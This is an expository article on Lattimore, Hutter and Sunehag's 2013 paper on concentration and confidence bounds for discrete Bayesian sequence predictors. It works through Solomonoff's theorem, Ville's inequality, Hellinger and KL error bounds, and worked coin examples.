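# Lattimore, Hutter and Sunehag on the concentration and confidence of Bayesian sequence predictors

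## The prediction problem and what was known before 2013

Bayesian sequence prediction is a method for forecasting the next symbol of a sequence when the process generating it is unknown. The forecaster starts with a list of candidate processes and a degree of belief in each, averages their forecasts in proportion to those beliefs, and revises the beliefs by Bayes' rule as symbols arrive. Mathematicians have long known that if the true process is on the list, the forecasts on average approach the true probabilities quickly. In *Concentration and Confidence for Discrete Bayesian Sequence Predictors*, Lattimore, Hutter and Sunehag (2013) studied how much the method's performance can differ from this average. The three worked at the Australian National University and presented the paper at the Algorithmic Learning Theory conference in Singapore in October 2013.

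Lattimore, Hutter and Sunehag asked how large the forecaster's total error can become on an unlucky sequence, one that happens to look like the output of the wrong process. They also asked how to bound the forecaster's present error when the true process is unknown and the error therefore cannot be measured directly. Their answers hold except with a small failure probability δ, which the user picks. In the title, "concentration" refers to the first question and "confidence" to the second. "Discrete" means that the list of candidates may be infinite, but it must be possible in principle to number them first, second, third and so on.

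### The setting

A source emits an infinite sequence ω = ω₁ω₂ω₃… of symbols from a finite or countable alphabet, according to a probability measure μ, called the true measure. For a finite string x, μ(x) is the probability that the sequence begins with x, and μ(a|x) = μ(xa)/μ(x) is the probability that the next symbol is a, given that the sequence begins with x. The forecaster knows only that μ belongs to a finite or countable set M of measures, called the model class.

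The members of M need not satisfy any further condition. Hutter (2007) points out in *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* that the symbols need not be independent, the source need not be stationary, and the next symbol may depend on the entire past. M can include a fair coin, or a machine whose behaviour changes permanently at step one million. Because past frequencies may be no guide to future ones, the usual statistical argument from frequencies does not apply, and proofs must rely instead on the assumption that M contains μ.

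Requiring a countable class excludes some familiar cases, such as the class of all coins with a bias between 0 and 1, because there are uncountably many biases. For smooth families of this kind with k adjustable parameters, Hutter gives a bound on the expected total error that grows like (k/2) ln n after n symbols, whereas the bound for a countable class does not grow with n.

Each model ν in M gets a prior weight w_ν > 0, and the weights sum to one. The Bayesian mixture ξ is the weighted average

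ξ(x) = Σ_ν w_ν ν(x).

After the string x, Bayes' rule changes the weight of ν to w_ν(x) = w_ν ν(x)/ξ(x). A model gains weight if it gave x more probability than the average, and loses weight if it gave x less. The forecast for the next symbol a is the average of the models' forecasts under the new weights, ξ(a|x) = Σ_ν w_ν(x) ν(a|x).

One property of the mixture does most of the work in what follows. Every term in the sum for ξ(x) is non-negative, so dropping all of them except the true one leaves

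ξ(x) ≥ w_μ μ(x) for every string x.

This is dominance. However long the string, the mixture gives it at least the fixed fraction w_μ of its true probability.

Restricting attention to mixtures adds little to the total loss. Ryabko (2018), in *Finite-time optimality of Bayesian predictors*, later showed that for any model class and any predictor, some Bayesian predictor with a discrete prior on the class matches that predictor's total loss up to a term of order log n.

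### Two measures of error

At each step there are two distributions over the next symbol, the true one and the mixture's, and the error is some distance between them. The 2013 paper uses two. The Hellinger error (strictly, the squared Hellinger distance) at step t is

h_t = Σ_a (√μ(a|ω_<t) − √ξ(a|ω_<t))²,

where ω_<t stands for the symbols before step t. The KL error, after Kullback and Leibler, is

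d_t = Σ_a μ(a|ω_<t) ln( μ(a|ω_<t) / ξ(a|ω_<t) ).

Both errors are zero exactly when the two forecasts agree. The Hellinger error is at most 2, while the KL error is unbounded. Their totals over all steps, H∞ and D∞, are random because they depend on which sequence the source emits.

The Hellinger error h is also never larger than the KL error d. If p denotes the true probabilities and q the mixture's, then d = −2 Σ p ln √(q/p). Since ln x ≤ x − 1, d is at least 2 Σ p (1 − √(q/p)) = 2 − 2 Σ √(pq), which is what h equals when the square in its definition is expanded.

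A small case makes the definitions concrete. Let the symbols be 0 and 1, and let M hold two models: a fair coin, which is the truth μ, and a source ν that emits only ones. Give each a weight of ½. Before any data the mixture's probability for a 1 is ½·½ + ½·1 = ¾. So

h₁ = (√0.5 − √0.75)² + (√0.5 − √0.25)² ≈ 0.068,

d₁ = ½ ln(0.5/0.75) + ½ ln(0.5/0.25) ≈ 0.144.

If the first toss comes up 1, the fair coin's weight falls to ⅓ and the forecast gets worse. The first 0 rules out ν, and the mixture's forecasts are exactly right from then on.

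| Symbols so far | Weight of the fair coin | Mixture's probability of a 1 | h | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1/2 | 0.750 | 0.068 | 0.144 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0.833 | 0.132 | 0.294 |
| 11 | 1/5 | 0.900 | 0.211 | 0.511 |
| any string with a 0 | 1 | 0.500 | 0 | 0 |

An unlucky sequence, in this example, is one that opens with a long run of ones.

### Solomonoff's theorem

The central result on average error goes back to Ray Solomonoff, who founded the theory of universal induction in 1964 and proved the theorem in 1978. Lattimore and colleagues state it in this form, with E for the average over sequences drawn from μ:

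E H∞ ≤ E D∞ ≤ ln(1/w_μ).

The proof is short. Given the past, d_t is the expected value of ln( μ(ω_t|ω_<t) / ξ(ω_t|ω_<t) ). Add these up over the first n steps. The conditional probabilities multiply together into the probability of the whole string (this is the chain rule), so the sum of logarithms collapses into one:

E(d₁ + … + d_n) = E ln( μ(ω₁…ω_n) / ξ(ω₁…ω_n) ).

By dominance, the ratio inside the logarithm is at most 1/w_μ for every string, so the right-hand side is at most ln(1/w_μ). This bound does not depend on n, so letting n tend to infinity gives the claim for D∞. The claim for H∞ follows because h_t ≤ d_t at every step.

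The 2013 version differs from the older ones only in permitting an infinite alphabet, which requires a check that the average of ln(μ/ξ) exists. It exists because ln(μ/ξ) never exceeds ln(1/w_μ) and cannot be very negative on average, since the expected value of ξ/μ is at most 1.

In the coin example the bound is ln 2 ≈ 0.693. The expected total KL error after n steps is ln 2 − 2⁻ⁿ ln(1 + 2ⁿ), which tends to ln 2, so the bound is tight for KL error in this example. (For n = 1 the formula gives 0.144, as in the table.) The expected total Hellinger error is much smaller, about 0.27.

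A finite total implies fast convergence because it limits how often the error can be large. Each step at which h_t is at least ε adds at least ε to the total, so the expected number of such steps, over the infinite future, is at most (1/ε) ln(1/w_μ). With w_μ = 1/1000 and ε = 0.01, that is 691 steps. It also follows that H∞ and D∞ are finite with probability one, and hence that h_t and d_t tend to zero. The bound on the expected total depends only weakly on the prior. With equal weights, a model class a thousand times larger adds only 6.9 to it.

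The theorem limits how many large errors there are, but not when they occur. Solomonoff, in *Three Kinds of Probabilistic Induction*, concludes that the errors on individual symbols must fall faster than 1/n. That is right if they fall steadily, but a finite sum also allows large errors that come late and ever more rarely.

When forecasts have small error, decisions based on them do almost as well as decisions based on the true probabilities. Suppose the forecaster must act at each step, suffers a loss between 0 and 1, and picks the action with the least expected loss under ξ. A rival who knows μ picks the action with the least expected loss under μ, and has total expected loss L over n steps. Hutter proves in *Convergence and Loss Bounds for Bayesian Sequence Prediction* that the forecaster's expected extra loss is at most D + √(4LD + D²), where D is the expected KL error over those steps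 and so at most ln(1/w_μ). If w_μ = 1/1000 and L = 10,000, the expected extra loss is at most about 533. As L grows, this bound shrinks relative to L.

### Solomonoff induction

So far the model class and the weights have been arbitrary. Solomonoff proposed including every computable model and giving more weight to the simpler ones. A model's simplicity depends on its Kolmogorov complexity K(ν), the length in bits of the shortest program that computes the model ν on some fixed universal computer. The weight of ν is about 2^(−K(ν)). These weights sum to at most one, so they can serve as a prior.

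With w_μ = 2^(−K(μ)) the theorem becomes

E D∞ ≤ K(μ) ln 2.

The expected total KL error is at most 0.693 times the length in bits of the shortest description of the true source. If a 1,000-bit program can describe the source, the expected total is at most 693 units, however long the sequence. Solomonoff originally stated the bound for the squared difference between the true and predicted probabilities of a 1 in a binary sequence, where it is half as large, but he notes that the proof also covers KL error.

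Hutter shows that replacing this prior with any other that a short program can compute improves the bound by at most a constant. Changing the universal computer also changes K by at most a constant. However, K is not computable, so nobody can run this predictor exactly. It serves instead as an ideal for judging practical methods.

Solomonoff's mixture also fails to fit the 2013 setting in one technical respect. Some programs print the start of a sequence, x, and then run forever without printing anything more. Because of these programs, the probabilities of x followed by 0 and x followed by 1 add up to less than the probability of x. An assignment of probabilities with this shortfall is called a semimeasure.

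No program can list exactly the computable proper measures, because that would require solving the halting problem. Leonid Levin therefore widened the class to all semimeasures that a program can approximate from below. A program can list that class, and the mixture over it is itself a member. A semimeasure's probabilities can sum to less than one, and Solomonoff preferred to rescale them at each step so that they sum to one.

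Lattimore and colleagues assume proper measures throughout, with weights that sum to exactly one. Their theorems therefore apply as stated to a mixture over only the computable measures. Extending them to Levin's larger mixture would require further argument.

### From the average to nearly every sequence

A quantity with a bounded average can still be very large on rare occasions. Markov's inequality is the standard tool for limiting the probability of such values. If a non-negative quantity has average m, it is at least m/δ with probability at most δ. Applied to Solomonoff's theorem, this gives a total error of at most (1/δ) ln(1/w_μ) with probability at least 1 − δ. The bound is weak when δ is small. For example, if w_μ = 1/1000 and δ is one in a million, it is about 6.9 million.

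For the Hellinger error, Hutter and Muchnik (2007), in *On semimeasures predicting Martin-Löf random sequences*, found something much stronger. They bounded the average of an exponential of the total:

E exp(H∞/2) ≤ 1/√w_μ.

Very large values of H∞ would make the exponential enormous, so for its average to stay finite they must be extremely rare.

The proof uses a device from earlier work by Vladimir Vovk, a third predictor ρ halfway between μ and ξ. At each step let ρ(a|x) be √(μ(a|x) ξ(a|x)), divided by the sum N of these square roots so that the probabilities add up to one. From the formula for the Hellinger error above, N = 1 − h/2, which is at most e^(−h/2). Dividing by N therefore multiplies the square root by at least e^(h/2). Over n steps these factors accumulate:

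ρ(ω₁…ω_n) ≥ √( μ(ω₁…ω_n) ξ(ω₁…ω_n) ) · exp( (h₁ + … + h_n)/2 ).

By dominance, the square root is at least √w_μ · μ(ω₁…ω_n). Summing both sides over all strings of length n gives 1 on the left, since ρ is a probability measure, and √w_μ times the expected exponential on the right. Rearranging and letting n grow gives the result.

Markov's inequality now does far better than before, because it acts on the exponential. For H∞ to reach ln(1/w_μ) + c, the quantity exp(H∞/2) must reach e^(c/2)/√w_μ, which is e^(c/2) times the bound on its average. The probability of that is at most e^(−c/2). Setting this equal to δ means c = 2 ln(1/δ), and so, with probability at least 1 − δ,

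H∞ ≤ ln(1/w_μ) + 2 ln(1/δ).

This bound adds a term logarithmic in the failure probability δ to the prior term, instead of multiplying the prior term by 1/δ. For w_μ = 1/1000 and δ = 1/1,000,000, this lowers the bound from 6.9 million to about 34.5.

Lattimore and colleagues call this bound "essentially unimprovable". Hutter and Muchnik report that if the ½ in the exponent is replaced by any constant above 1, the average becomes infinite for some biased coin, whatever the predictor. For Solomonoff's universal mixture, the average can become infinite with any constant above ½. Hutter and Muchnik's lemma also allows the predictor to be a semimeasure, so it covers the universal mixture, which the 2013 theorems do not.

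Hutter and Muchnik used the lemma to study a different problem, whether universal predictors converge on every individual sequence that passes all computable tests of randomness. They proved that some do not. The sequences on which these predictors fail have total probability zero, so the result does not conflict with any of the bounds here.

Because h_t ≤ d_t, the available bound on the Hellinger error does not limit the KL error, which can be much larger. With two symbols, if the mixture gives probability one in a billion to a symbol that the true source emits half the time, the Hellinger error at that step is about 0.59 and the KL error about 9.7. As the mixture's probability shrinks further, the Hellinger error barely changes, while the KL error grows without limit. Yet it is the KL error that adds up neatly under the chain rule and for which Solomonoff's bound can be exact. Before 2013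 the only general high-probability bound on the total KL error came from Markov's inequality, with a factor of 1/δ.

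## How large the total KL error can be

With probability at least 1 − δ, Markov's inequality limits the total KL error to ln(1/w_μ)/δ. Lattimore and colleagues proved a bound that is far smaller when δ is small. Their Theorem 3 is that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

D∞ ≤ e · ln(6/δ) · ( ln(2/δ) + ln(1/w_μ) ),

where e ≈ 2.718 is the base of natural logarithms. The failure probability now enters only through logarithms, but two of them multiply each other. Hutter and Muchnik's bound on the Hellinger error has just one. For a true measure with prior weight 1/1000, the three bounds compare as follows.

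| δ | KL error, from Markov's inequality | KL error, from Theorem 3 | Hellinger error, from Hutter and Muchnik |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 69 | 110 | 11.5 |
| 0.01 | 691 | 212 | 16.1 |
| 1/1,000,000 | 6.9 million | 909 | 34.5 |

At this prior weight, Markov's inequality gives the better KL bound until δ falls to about 0.05. Theorem 3 is useful when the bound must hold with very high probability.

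Markov's inequality works poorly for showing that an event is very rare but well for showing that its probability is below about a third, so the proof of Theorem 3 applies it many times to get bounds of the second kind. The proof cuts the sequence into blocks so that, whatever has happened already, a further block occurs with probability at most 1/e. These bounds multiply, which makes a long chain of blocks very improbable.

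### Ville's inequality

The proof also needs a limit on how far the data can lower the posterior weight of the true measure μ. After the string x, this weight is w_μ μ(x)/ξ(x), so the proof has to limit the ratio ξ(x)/μ(x). A ratio of 1,000 means that the weight has dropped to a thousandth of its initial value, w_μ.

The ratio starts at 1, and its expected value under μ never exceeds 1. At any single time fixed in advance, then, Markov's inequality shows that the ratio is 1/δ or more with probability at most δ. The French mathematician Jean Ville proved in 1939 that the same limit holds for all times together:

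μ( ξ/μ ever reaches 1/δ ) ≤ δ.

*A Generalisation of Ville's Inequality to Monotonic Lower Bounds and Thresholds* (2025) describes this as Markov's inequality strengthened by a search over time steps. The search leaves the threshold and the probability unchanged.

To prove this, let A be the set of strings x at which the ratio ξ(x)/μ(x) first reaches 1/δ. Each string x in A satisfies μ(x) ≤ δ ξ(x). No string in A is the beginning of another, so a sequence can begin with at most one of them, and their probabilities under ξ add up to at most 1. Their probabilities under μ therefore add up to at most δ.

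In the earlier example, the truth is a fair coin, its only rival always produces ones, and each has weight ½. After n ones and no zeros the ratio is (1 + 2ⁿ)/2. It first reaches 1,024 after eleven ones, which has probability 1/2,048 under the fair coin, half the bound from Ville's inequality. *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (de la Peña, Klass and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact formula for the gap between the probability and the bound. For ratios like ξ/μ, one term in the formula is the probability, under ξ, that the ratio does not reach the threshold. Here that term is almost ½, because half of the mixture is the fair coin, and it accounts for nearly all of the gap.

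### The proof, block by block

After any string x, the mixture's later forecasts are those of a fresh Bayesian mixture whose prior weights are the current posterior weights. Solomonoff's theorem applies to this restarted mixture too. The expected KL error still to come is therefore at most

ln(1/w_μ(x)) = ln( ξ(x)/μ(x) ) + ln(1/w_μ).

After ten ones in the coin example, the fair coin's weight is 1/1,025, so the expected future error is at most ln 1,025 ≈ 6.9.

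Each block's KL errors may sum to at most e times this expression, evaluated where the block starts. The next block begins at the first step whose error would take the sum over that limit. Because d_t depends only on the symbols before step t, an observer who knew μ could place the division without looking ahead. Such a rule is called a stopping time.

By Markov's inequality, the future error exceeds e times the bound on its expected value with probability at most 1/e. So each block, once it begins, ends with probability at most 1/e and otherwise continues forever. Block L + 1 occurs only if the first L blocks all end, which has probability at most e^(−L). If L is ln(2/δ) rounded up to a whole number, the probability of more than L blocks is at most δ/2.

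Ville's inequality implies that, with probability at least 1 − δ/2, the ratio ξ/μ always stays below 2/δ. In that case, no budget exceeds e · ( ln(2/δ) + ln(1/w_μ) ).

The union bound joins the two parts: the chance that at least one of two things goes wrong is at most the sum of their separate chances, here δ. On every other sequence there are at most L blocks and each stays within its budget, so

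D∞ ≤ L · e · ( ln(2/δ) + ln(1/w_μ) ).

Rounding up adds less than 1, so L is less than ln(2/δ) + 1 = ln(2e/δ). Since 2e is about 5.4, this is below ln(6/δ), which gives the theorem. One logarithm of 1/δ comes from the number of blocks and the other from the size of each block.

The constant e is the best choice for this argument. If the budget were *a* times the expected error instead, the number of blocks would be about ln(2/δ)/ln *a*. The total would be proportional to *a*/ln *a*, which is smallest at *a* = e.

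### A class that nearly attains the bound

Lattimore and colleagues call Theorem 3 "close to unimprovable". Their evidence is Proposition 4, which uses the fair coin and the rival that always produces ones, now with weight w for the coin and 1 − w for the rival. Write m for log₂(1/δ), so that m = 10 when δ = 1/1,024. Then, with probability at least δ,

D∞ > (m/4) · ( (m − 3) ln 2 + 2 ln((1−w)/w) ).

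To see why, suppose the sequence opens with n ones, where n is m rounded down. The fair coin does this with probability 2⁻ⁿ, which is at least δ. After k ones the mixture's probability for a zero is at most (w/(1−w)) · 2^(−k−1), although the true probability is still ½. The KL error at that step is therefore at least

½ · ( (k − 1) ln 2 + ln((1−w)/w) ).

Each additional one raises this quantity by ½ ln 2, or about 0.35. Because the error grows linearly with k, the total grows like n². Since n is proportional to ln(1/δ), the total grows like the square of ln(1/δ).

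With equal weights, after k 1s the mixture predicts a 0 with probability 1/(2^(k+1) + 2), and the exact KL error is ln(2^k + 1) − ½ ln(2^(k+1) + 1). The totals below include the error of the forecast made after the last 1 shown.

| Ones so far | Mixture's probability of a zero | h | d | Total Hellinger error | Total KL error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1/34 | 0.36 | 1.08 | 1.07 | 2.81 |
| 6 | 1/130 | 0.47 | 1.74 | 1.96 | 5.97 |
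| 8 | 1/514 | 0.52 | 2.43 | 2.98 | 10.48 |
| 10 | 1/2,050 | 0.55 | 3.12 | 4.08 | 16.38 |
| 20 | 1/2,097,154 | 0.58 | 6.58 | 9.86 | 66.63 |

Ten ones in a row have probability 1/1,024. Over the first 11 predictions of such a sequence, the KL error totals about 16.4 and the Hellinger error about 4.1. At δ = 1/1,024, Theorem 3 gives an upper bound of about 197 on the total KL error, compared with 710 from Markov's inequality. Proposition 4 gives a lower bound of 12.1, which is below 16.4 because its derivation drops some positive terms and rounds conservatively. Hutter and Muchnik's upper bound on the total Hellinger error is about 14.6.

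For any δ below 1/1,024, a valid bound must be at least 16.4, because the total reaches that value with probability greater than δ. Theorem 3's bound is therefore at most about twelve times too large here. The excess arises because the proof allows for eight blocks and gives each the largest possible budget, about 22.6, while the 11 predictions in this example occupy only three. In the run of ones, the first block covers predictions 1 to 4, the second covers 5 to 8, and the third begins at prediction 9. Each new block also requires four more ones, which have probability 1/16, well below the 1/e that the proof assumes.

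As δ tends to zero with the weights fixed, the ratio of the upper bound in Theorem 3 to the lower bound in Proposition 4 tends to 4e ln 2, or about 7.5. The constant in the upper bound could perhaps be smaller, but any general bound must include the squared logarithm.

The lower bound in Proposition 4 also depends on the prior weight w. It contains the product of m and ln((1−w)/w), so an unlucky sequence raises the bound more when w is small. If the coin's weight is 1/1,000 and δ is 1/1,024, the lower bound rises from 12.1 to about 47. The upper bound on Hellinger error adds the terms for prior weight and δ instead of multiplying them, and is only about 21 here.

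### Why the Hellinger error behaves better

During the run of ones, the mixture's probability for a zero approaches 0, while the true probability stays at 1/2. The KL error per step keeps growing, but the Hellinger error per step levels off at 2 − √2 ≈ 0.59, so the total Hellinger error over n ones grows only in proportion to n. Doubling the run from ten ones to twenty multiplies the total KL error by about four and the total Hellinger error by about 2.4.

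The same example shows why Hutter and Muchnik's exponential method cannot work for KL error. A run of exactly n ones has probability 2^(−n−1), and its total KL error is roughly (n²/4) ln 2. For any constant c > 0, exp(c D∞) then grows like 2^(cn²/4), faster than the probabilities shrink, so its average is infinite.

A second route to a bound like Theorem 3 makes the link between the two errors explicit. According to a lemma in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023), if the true distribution never gives an event more than V times the probability that the forecast gives it, then d ≤ (2 + ln V) h. For a Bayesian mixture, V is at most 1/w_μ(x), by dominance. Ville's inequality keeps 1/w_μ(x) below 2/(δ w_μ) at every step, except with probability δ/2. Combining this with Hutter and Muchnik's bound, also at failure probability δ/2, gives

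D∞ ≤ ( 2 + ln(2/δ) + ln(1/w_μ) ) · ( ln(1/w_μ) + 2 ln(2/δ) )

with probability at least 1 − δ. The additional logarithm is the price of converting Hellinger error into KL error when the mixture may have nearly excluded something possible. In the coin example at δ = 1/1,024 this comes to about 164, a little better than the 197 of Theorem 3. But it contains the square of ln(1/w_μ), while Theorem 3 contains only the first power, so Theorem 3 is much better when the prior weight is extremely small, as it usually is in Solomonoff induction.

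Statisticians have since found a similar gap in a simpler problem, estimating the probabilities of K possible outcomes from n independent samples. In *Nearly Minimax Discrete Distribution Estimation in Kullback-Leibler Divergence with High Probability*, van der Hoeven, Olkhovskaia and van Erven (2025) showed that no method can guarantee a KL error of smaller order than (K + ln K · ln(1/δ))/n. For squared Hellinger distance, the best order is (K + ln(1/δ))/n, without the factor ln K. Simply using the observed frequencies as estimates achieves this smaller order for KL error too if every outcome has probability at least 32 ln(K/δ)/n. The larger KL error again comes from underestimated possibilities, here outcomes so rare that the sample may miss them.

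Mourtada (2025), in *Estimation of discrete distributions in relative entropy*, independently studied the same problem for Laplace's rule, which adds one to the count of each outcome before computing frequencies. This rule is a Bayesian predictor with a uniform prior over all distributions on the K outcomes. Its guarantee contains the term ln(1/δ) · ln ln(1/δ), so it too grows faster than ln(1/δ) as δ shrinks. Mourtada found that a forecaster who fixes δ in advance can do better by adding ln(1/δ)/K to each count instead of one, whenever ln(1/δ)/K is greater than one. A guarantee that must hold with higher confidence therefore requires the forecaster to reserve more probability for outcomes not yet seen.

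Lattimore and colleagues draw a practical lesson about total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. It equals half the sum of the absolute differences between the distributions. Researchers often bound its square by d/2, using Pinsker's inequality for KL divergence, but the square is also at most h.

For average error, KL error gives a tighter bound than Hellinger error. In the coin example, Solomonoff's theorem and Pinsker's inequality limit the expected number of steps with a total variation distance of 0.1 or more to ln 2/0.02, or about 35, while the limit from Hellinger error is 69. Hellinger error gives the tighter bound for a guarantee that fails with probability at most 1/1,024. Hutter and Muchnik's bound then limits the number of such steps to about 1,460, compared with about 9,900 from Theorem 3 and Pinsker's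 inequality.

*The Statistical Complexity of Interactive Decision Making* (2021), a later paper on learning to make decisions, measures error by Hellinger distance from the outset. It contains a general form of the Hellinger bound for forecasters who need not be Bayesian. With probability at least 1 − δ, the total Hellinger error is at most the forecaster's total logarithmic loss minus that of the best model in the class, plus 2 ln(1/δ). The total logarithmic loss is the sum of −ln of the probability given to each symbol that occurs. For a mixture with equal weights on K models, the difference between the two losses is at most ln K, which gives Hutter and Muchnik's bound again.

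## Error bounds that the predictor can compute for itself

The bounds on total error do not determine how much of it falls on the current forecast, and a forecaster who does not know μ cannot calculate d_t or h_t directly. Someone estimating the bias of a coin from independent tosses can use Hoeffding's inequality, which gives a margin of error that depends only on δ and the number of tosses. Lattimore and colleagues constructed similar confidence bounds, d̂_t and ĥ_t, for arbitrary sources. These use only the data and the prior, and with probability at least 1 − δ they are at least as large as d_t and h_t at every step.

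### Expected information gain

The bound on KL error starts from the quantity

c_t = Σ_ν w_ν(ω_<t) d_t(ν‖ξ),

where d_t(ν‖ξ) is the KL error the mixture would be making if ν were the truth. So c_t is the KL error averaged over the forecaster's current beliefs. It also equals the amount the forecaster expects to learn from the next symbol about which model is true, hence its name, the expected information gain. Nothing in it depends on μ.

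The fair coin and the source that emits only ones again have weight ½ each. Before any data, the mixture's KL error is 0.144 if the coin is the true source and 0.288 if the other is, so c₁ is 0.216.

The true measure contributes w_μ(ω_<t) d_t to the sum, and the other terms are not negative. By Ville's inequality, the posterior weight of μ never falls below δ w_μ, except with probability at most δ. As long as it stays above that level, c_t is at least δ w_μ d_t, and therefore

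d_t ≤ d̂_t, where d̂_t = c_t / (w_μ δ).

### The plausible set

For the Hellinger error, Lattimore and colleagues keep a shrinking list of models. The plausible set M_t contains every model whose posterior weight has never fallen below δ w_μ. Posterior weights sum to one, so the set has at most 1/(δ w_μ) members, even if the model class is infinite. The bound is the largest weighted distance between a plausible model's forecast and the mixture's:

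ĥ_t = max over ν in M_t of (w_ν/w_μ) h_t(ν, ξ).

While μ is in the set, ĥ_t is at least h_t, because ĥ_t is a maximum over the set and μ contributes the value h_t. By Ville's inequality again, μ stays in the set forever with probability at least 1 − δ. Together, these two arguments give Theorem 8. If the weight of μ never falls too far, both bounds hold at all steps simultaneously.

The coin example also shows how the guarantee can fail. With δ = 0.1, a model leaves the plausible set once its weight drops below 0.05. After four ones the fair coin has weight 1/17 and stays in the set. After five it has weight 1/33 and is permanently removed, even though it is the true model. The forecaster then computes ĥ = 0.015, while the actual Hellinger error is 0.42. Five ones in a row have probability 1/32, which is within the permitted failure probability of 1/10.

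### How large the bounds are in total

A bound that stayed large for ever would be valid and useless, so the next step is to show that d̂_t and ĥ_t shrink. For c_t this is Theorem 5:

E C∞ ≤ Ent(w)/w_μ, where Ent(w) = Σ_ν w_ν ln(1/w_ν).

Suppose someone drew a model at random from the prior and then drew the sequence from that model, so that the sequence came from the mixture ξ. The expected total of c_t would be the average over ν of the total KL error when ν is true. Solomonoff's theorem limits that error to ln(1/w_ν), and the average of ln(1/w_ν) is Ent(w). The expected information gained about which model is true therefore cannot exceed the initial uncertainty. The sequence actually comes from μ, but by dominance μ gives each event at most 1/w_μ times its probability under ξ, so the expected total under μ is at most Ent(w)/w_μ.

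With K equally weighted models, Theorem 5 gives K ln K. Theorem 6 improves this greatly, to

E C∞ ≤ 6 ln²K + 14 ln K + 8.

For K = 1,000 the two bounds are about 6,900 and 390. The proof of Theorem 6 divides time into stages according to how high the ratio μ/ξ has climbed, in powers of e. At a stage where the ratio is about e^β, moving from probabilities under ξ to probabilities under μ costs a factor of about e^β, but under ξ the chance of ever reaching that stage is at most e^(−β). The two factors cancel. The ratio cannot exceed K, so there are only about ln K stages, and each contributes a multiple of ln K. (The last line of the published proof has 2 where it should have e. Exact sums give about 6.5 ln²K + 13.3 ln K + 6.8, a little more than the stated bound once K exceeds 14.)

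Theorem 9 follows by dividing by w_μ δ. The expected total of d̂_t is at most Ent(w)/(δ w_μ²), so by Markov's inequality the total is at most Ent(w)/(δ² w_μ²) with probability at least 1 − δ.

Theorem 10 concerns ĥ_t. As printed, it limits the expected total to

(2/w_μ) · ( ln(1/w_μ) + ln(1/δ) + Ent(w) ),

and, with probability at least 1 − δ, the total itself to (2/w_μ) · ( 2 ln(1/w_μ) + 5 ln(1/δ) + 3 Ent(w) ). The squared Hellinger distance between a plausible model and the mixture is at most twice the sum of their squared distances from the truth. The mixture's distances from the truth add up to H∞, which earlier theorems already control. That leaves the plausible model's distance from the truth, and here the argument is that a model cannot make forecasts very different from the true ones for long without the data removing it from the set.

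By Lemma 11, when μ is true, ln(ν/μ) falls by at least h_t(ν, μ) in expectation at each step. The logarithm starts at 0, so if the model drops out once ν/μ falls below κ, the distances up to that point should have an expected total of about ln(1/κ).

The lemma gives the bound as ln(1/κ), which is slightly too small because the final symbol can take the ratio ν/μ far below κ. If μ is a fair coin, ν always produces ones and κ is ½, the expected total is 1.17, while ln 2 is 0.69. The bound ln(1/κ) + 2 is correct. The proof uses the function that equals 2 + 2 ln u when u is at least 1 and 2u otherwise, where u = √(ν/(κμ)). This function is concave and never negative, it starts at ln(1/κ) + 2, and its expected value falls by at least h_t(ν, μ) at every step before the model drops out.

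Two more slips affect the proof of Theorem 10. In bounding H∞ with high probability it loses a term 2 ln(1/w_μ), which should raise the coefficient of ln(1/w_μ) from 2 to 4. It also inverts the ratio w_μ/w_ν from the definition of the plausible set. With the ratio the right way up, every plausible model satisfies ν/μ ≥ δ w_μ², and the corrected lemma gives an expected total of at most

(2/w_μ) · ( 3 ln(1/w_μ) + ln(1/δ) + 2 ).

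The high-probability bound also needs larger constants. For K equally weighted models the orders of growth remain as published:

| Bound | Expected total | Total with probability at least 1 − δ |
|---|---|---|
| d̂_t | (K/δ) ln²K | (K/δ²) ln²K |
| ĥ_t | K (ln K + ln(1/δ)) | K (ln K + ln(1/δ)) |

Both bounds are at least proportional to K, whereas the actual expected error grows like ln K. The two bounds differ most in their dependence on δ. Lowering δ from 0.01 to 0.0001 multiplies the expected total of d̂_t by 100, but adds only a constant times 4.6 K to the bound for ĥ_t.

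Lattimore and colleagues suspected that a logarithm of 1/δ should be enough for KL error too. The conversion lemma from *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* supports them. While μ keeps a posterior weight of at least δ w_μ, the lemma gives

d_t ≤ ( 2 + ln(1/(δ w_μ)) ) · ĥ_t.

A forecaster can compute the right-hand side as easily as ĥ_t. With equal weights, the expected total of the right-hand side grows like K(ln(K/δ))².

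### An example with 100 models

Proposition 7 shows that the squared logarithm in Theorem 6 is necessary. Its class has K deterministic models. Model k produces k ones and then zeros for ever, with k running from 0 to K − 1, and the truth is the model with the longest run of ones. The expected total of c_t then exceeds ½ ln²K − 1. (The last line of the printed proof has ln K in place of ln²K, but the sum just before it, of (ln t)/t for t up to K, does grow like ½ ln²K.)

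Let K = 100, with equal weights and δ = 0.1. Each further 1 eliminates exactly one model, the one that predicted a 0 at that point. If m models remain, the mixture assigns probability 1/m to a 0. The mixture is nearly right, but one of the remaining models assigns probability 1 to a 0, and the forecaster has no evidence against that model.

| Ones so far | Models left | h | ĥ | d | d̂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
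| 0 | 100 | 0.010 | 1.80 | 0.010 | 56 |
| 50 | 50 | 0.020 | 1.72 | 0.020 | 98 |
| 90 | 10 | 0.103 | 1.37 | 0.105 | 325 |
| 98 | 2 | 0.586 | 0.59 | 0.693 | 693 |

Over the whole sequence, the KL error totals ln 100 ≈ 4.6 and the Hellinger error about 4.4. The bounds that the predictor can compute are much larger. The Hellinger bound ĥ_t totals about 163. The KL bound d̂_t is 1,000 times the expected information gain, which totals 14.4, so d̂_t totals about 14,400. Converting ĥ_t into a bound on KL error by the inequality above gives a total of about 1,450.

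At the start, the forecaster's bound has to cover every model, including the one that never produces a one, for which the error really would be 1.8. Lattimore and colleagues describe the growth in K as a worst case, which arises when only one model at a time differs from the mixture. In this class ĥ_t totals about 2K − 4√K, so the factor K in Theorem 10 cannot be removed. The example does not show whether the extra ln K is also needed, although the paper calls the theorem tight.

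### The prior weight of the truth

Both bounds contain w_μ, the prior weight of the true model, which the forecaster cannot identify. In a finite class of K models with equal weights, w_μ is 1/K whichever model is true. Equal weights are impossible for an infinite class, so the forecaster must guess a value w. The guarantee still holds if w is below w_μ, but the plausible set and the bounds are larger, and the guaranteed total grows like (1/w) ln(1/w). If w is above w_μ, the guarantee no longer applies. Lattimore and colleagues suggest either a cautious fixed guess or one that decreases slowly, such as 1/√t, but they leave analyzing the decreasing guess to future work.

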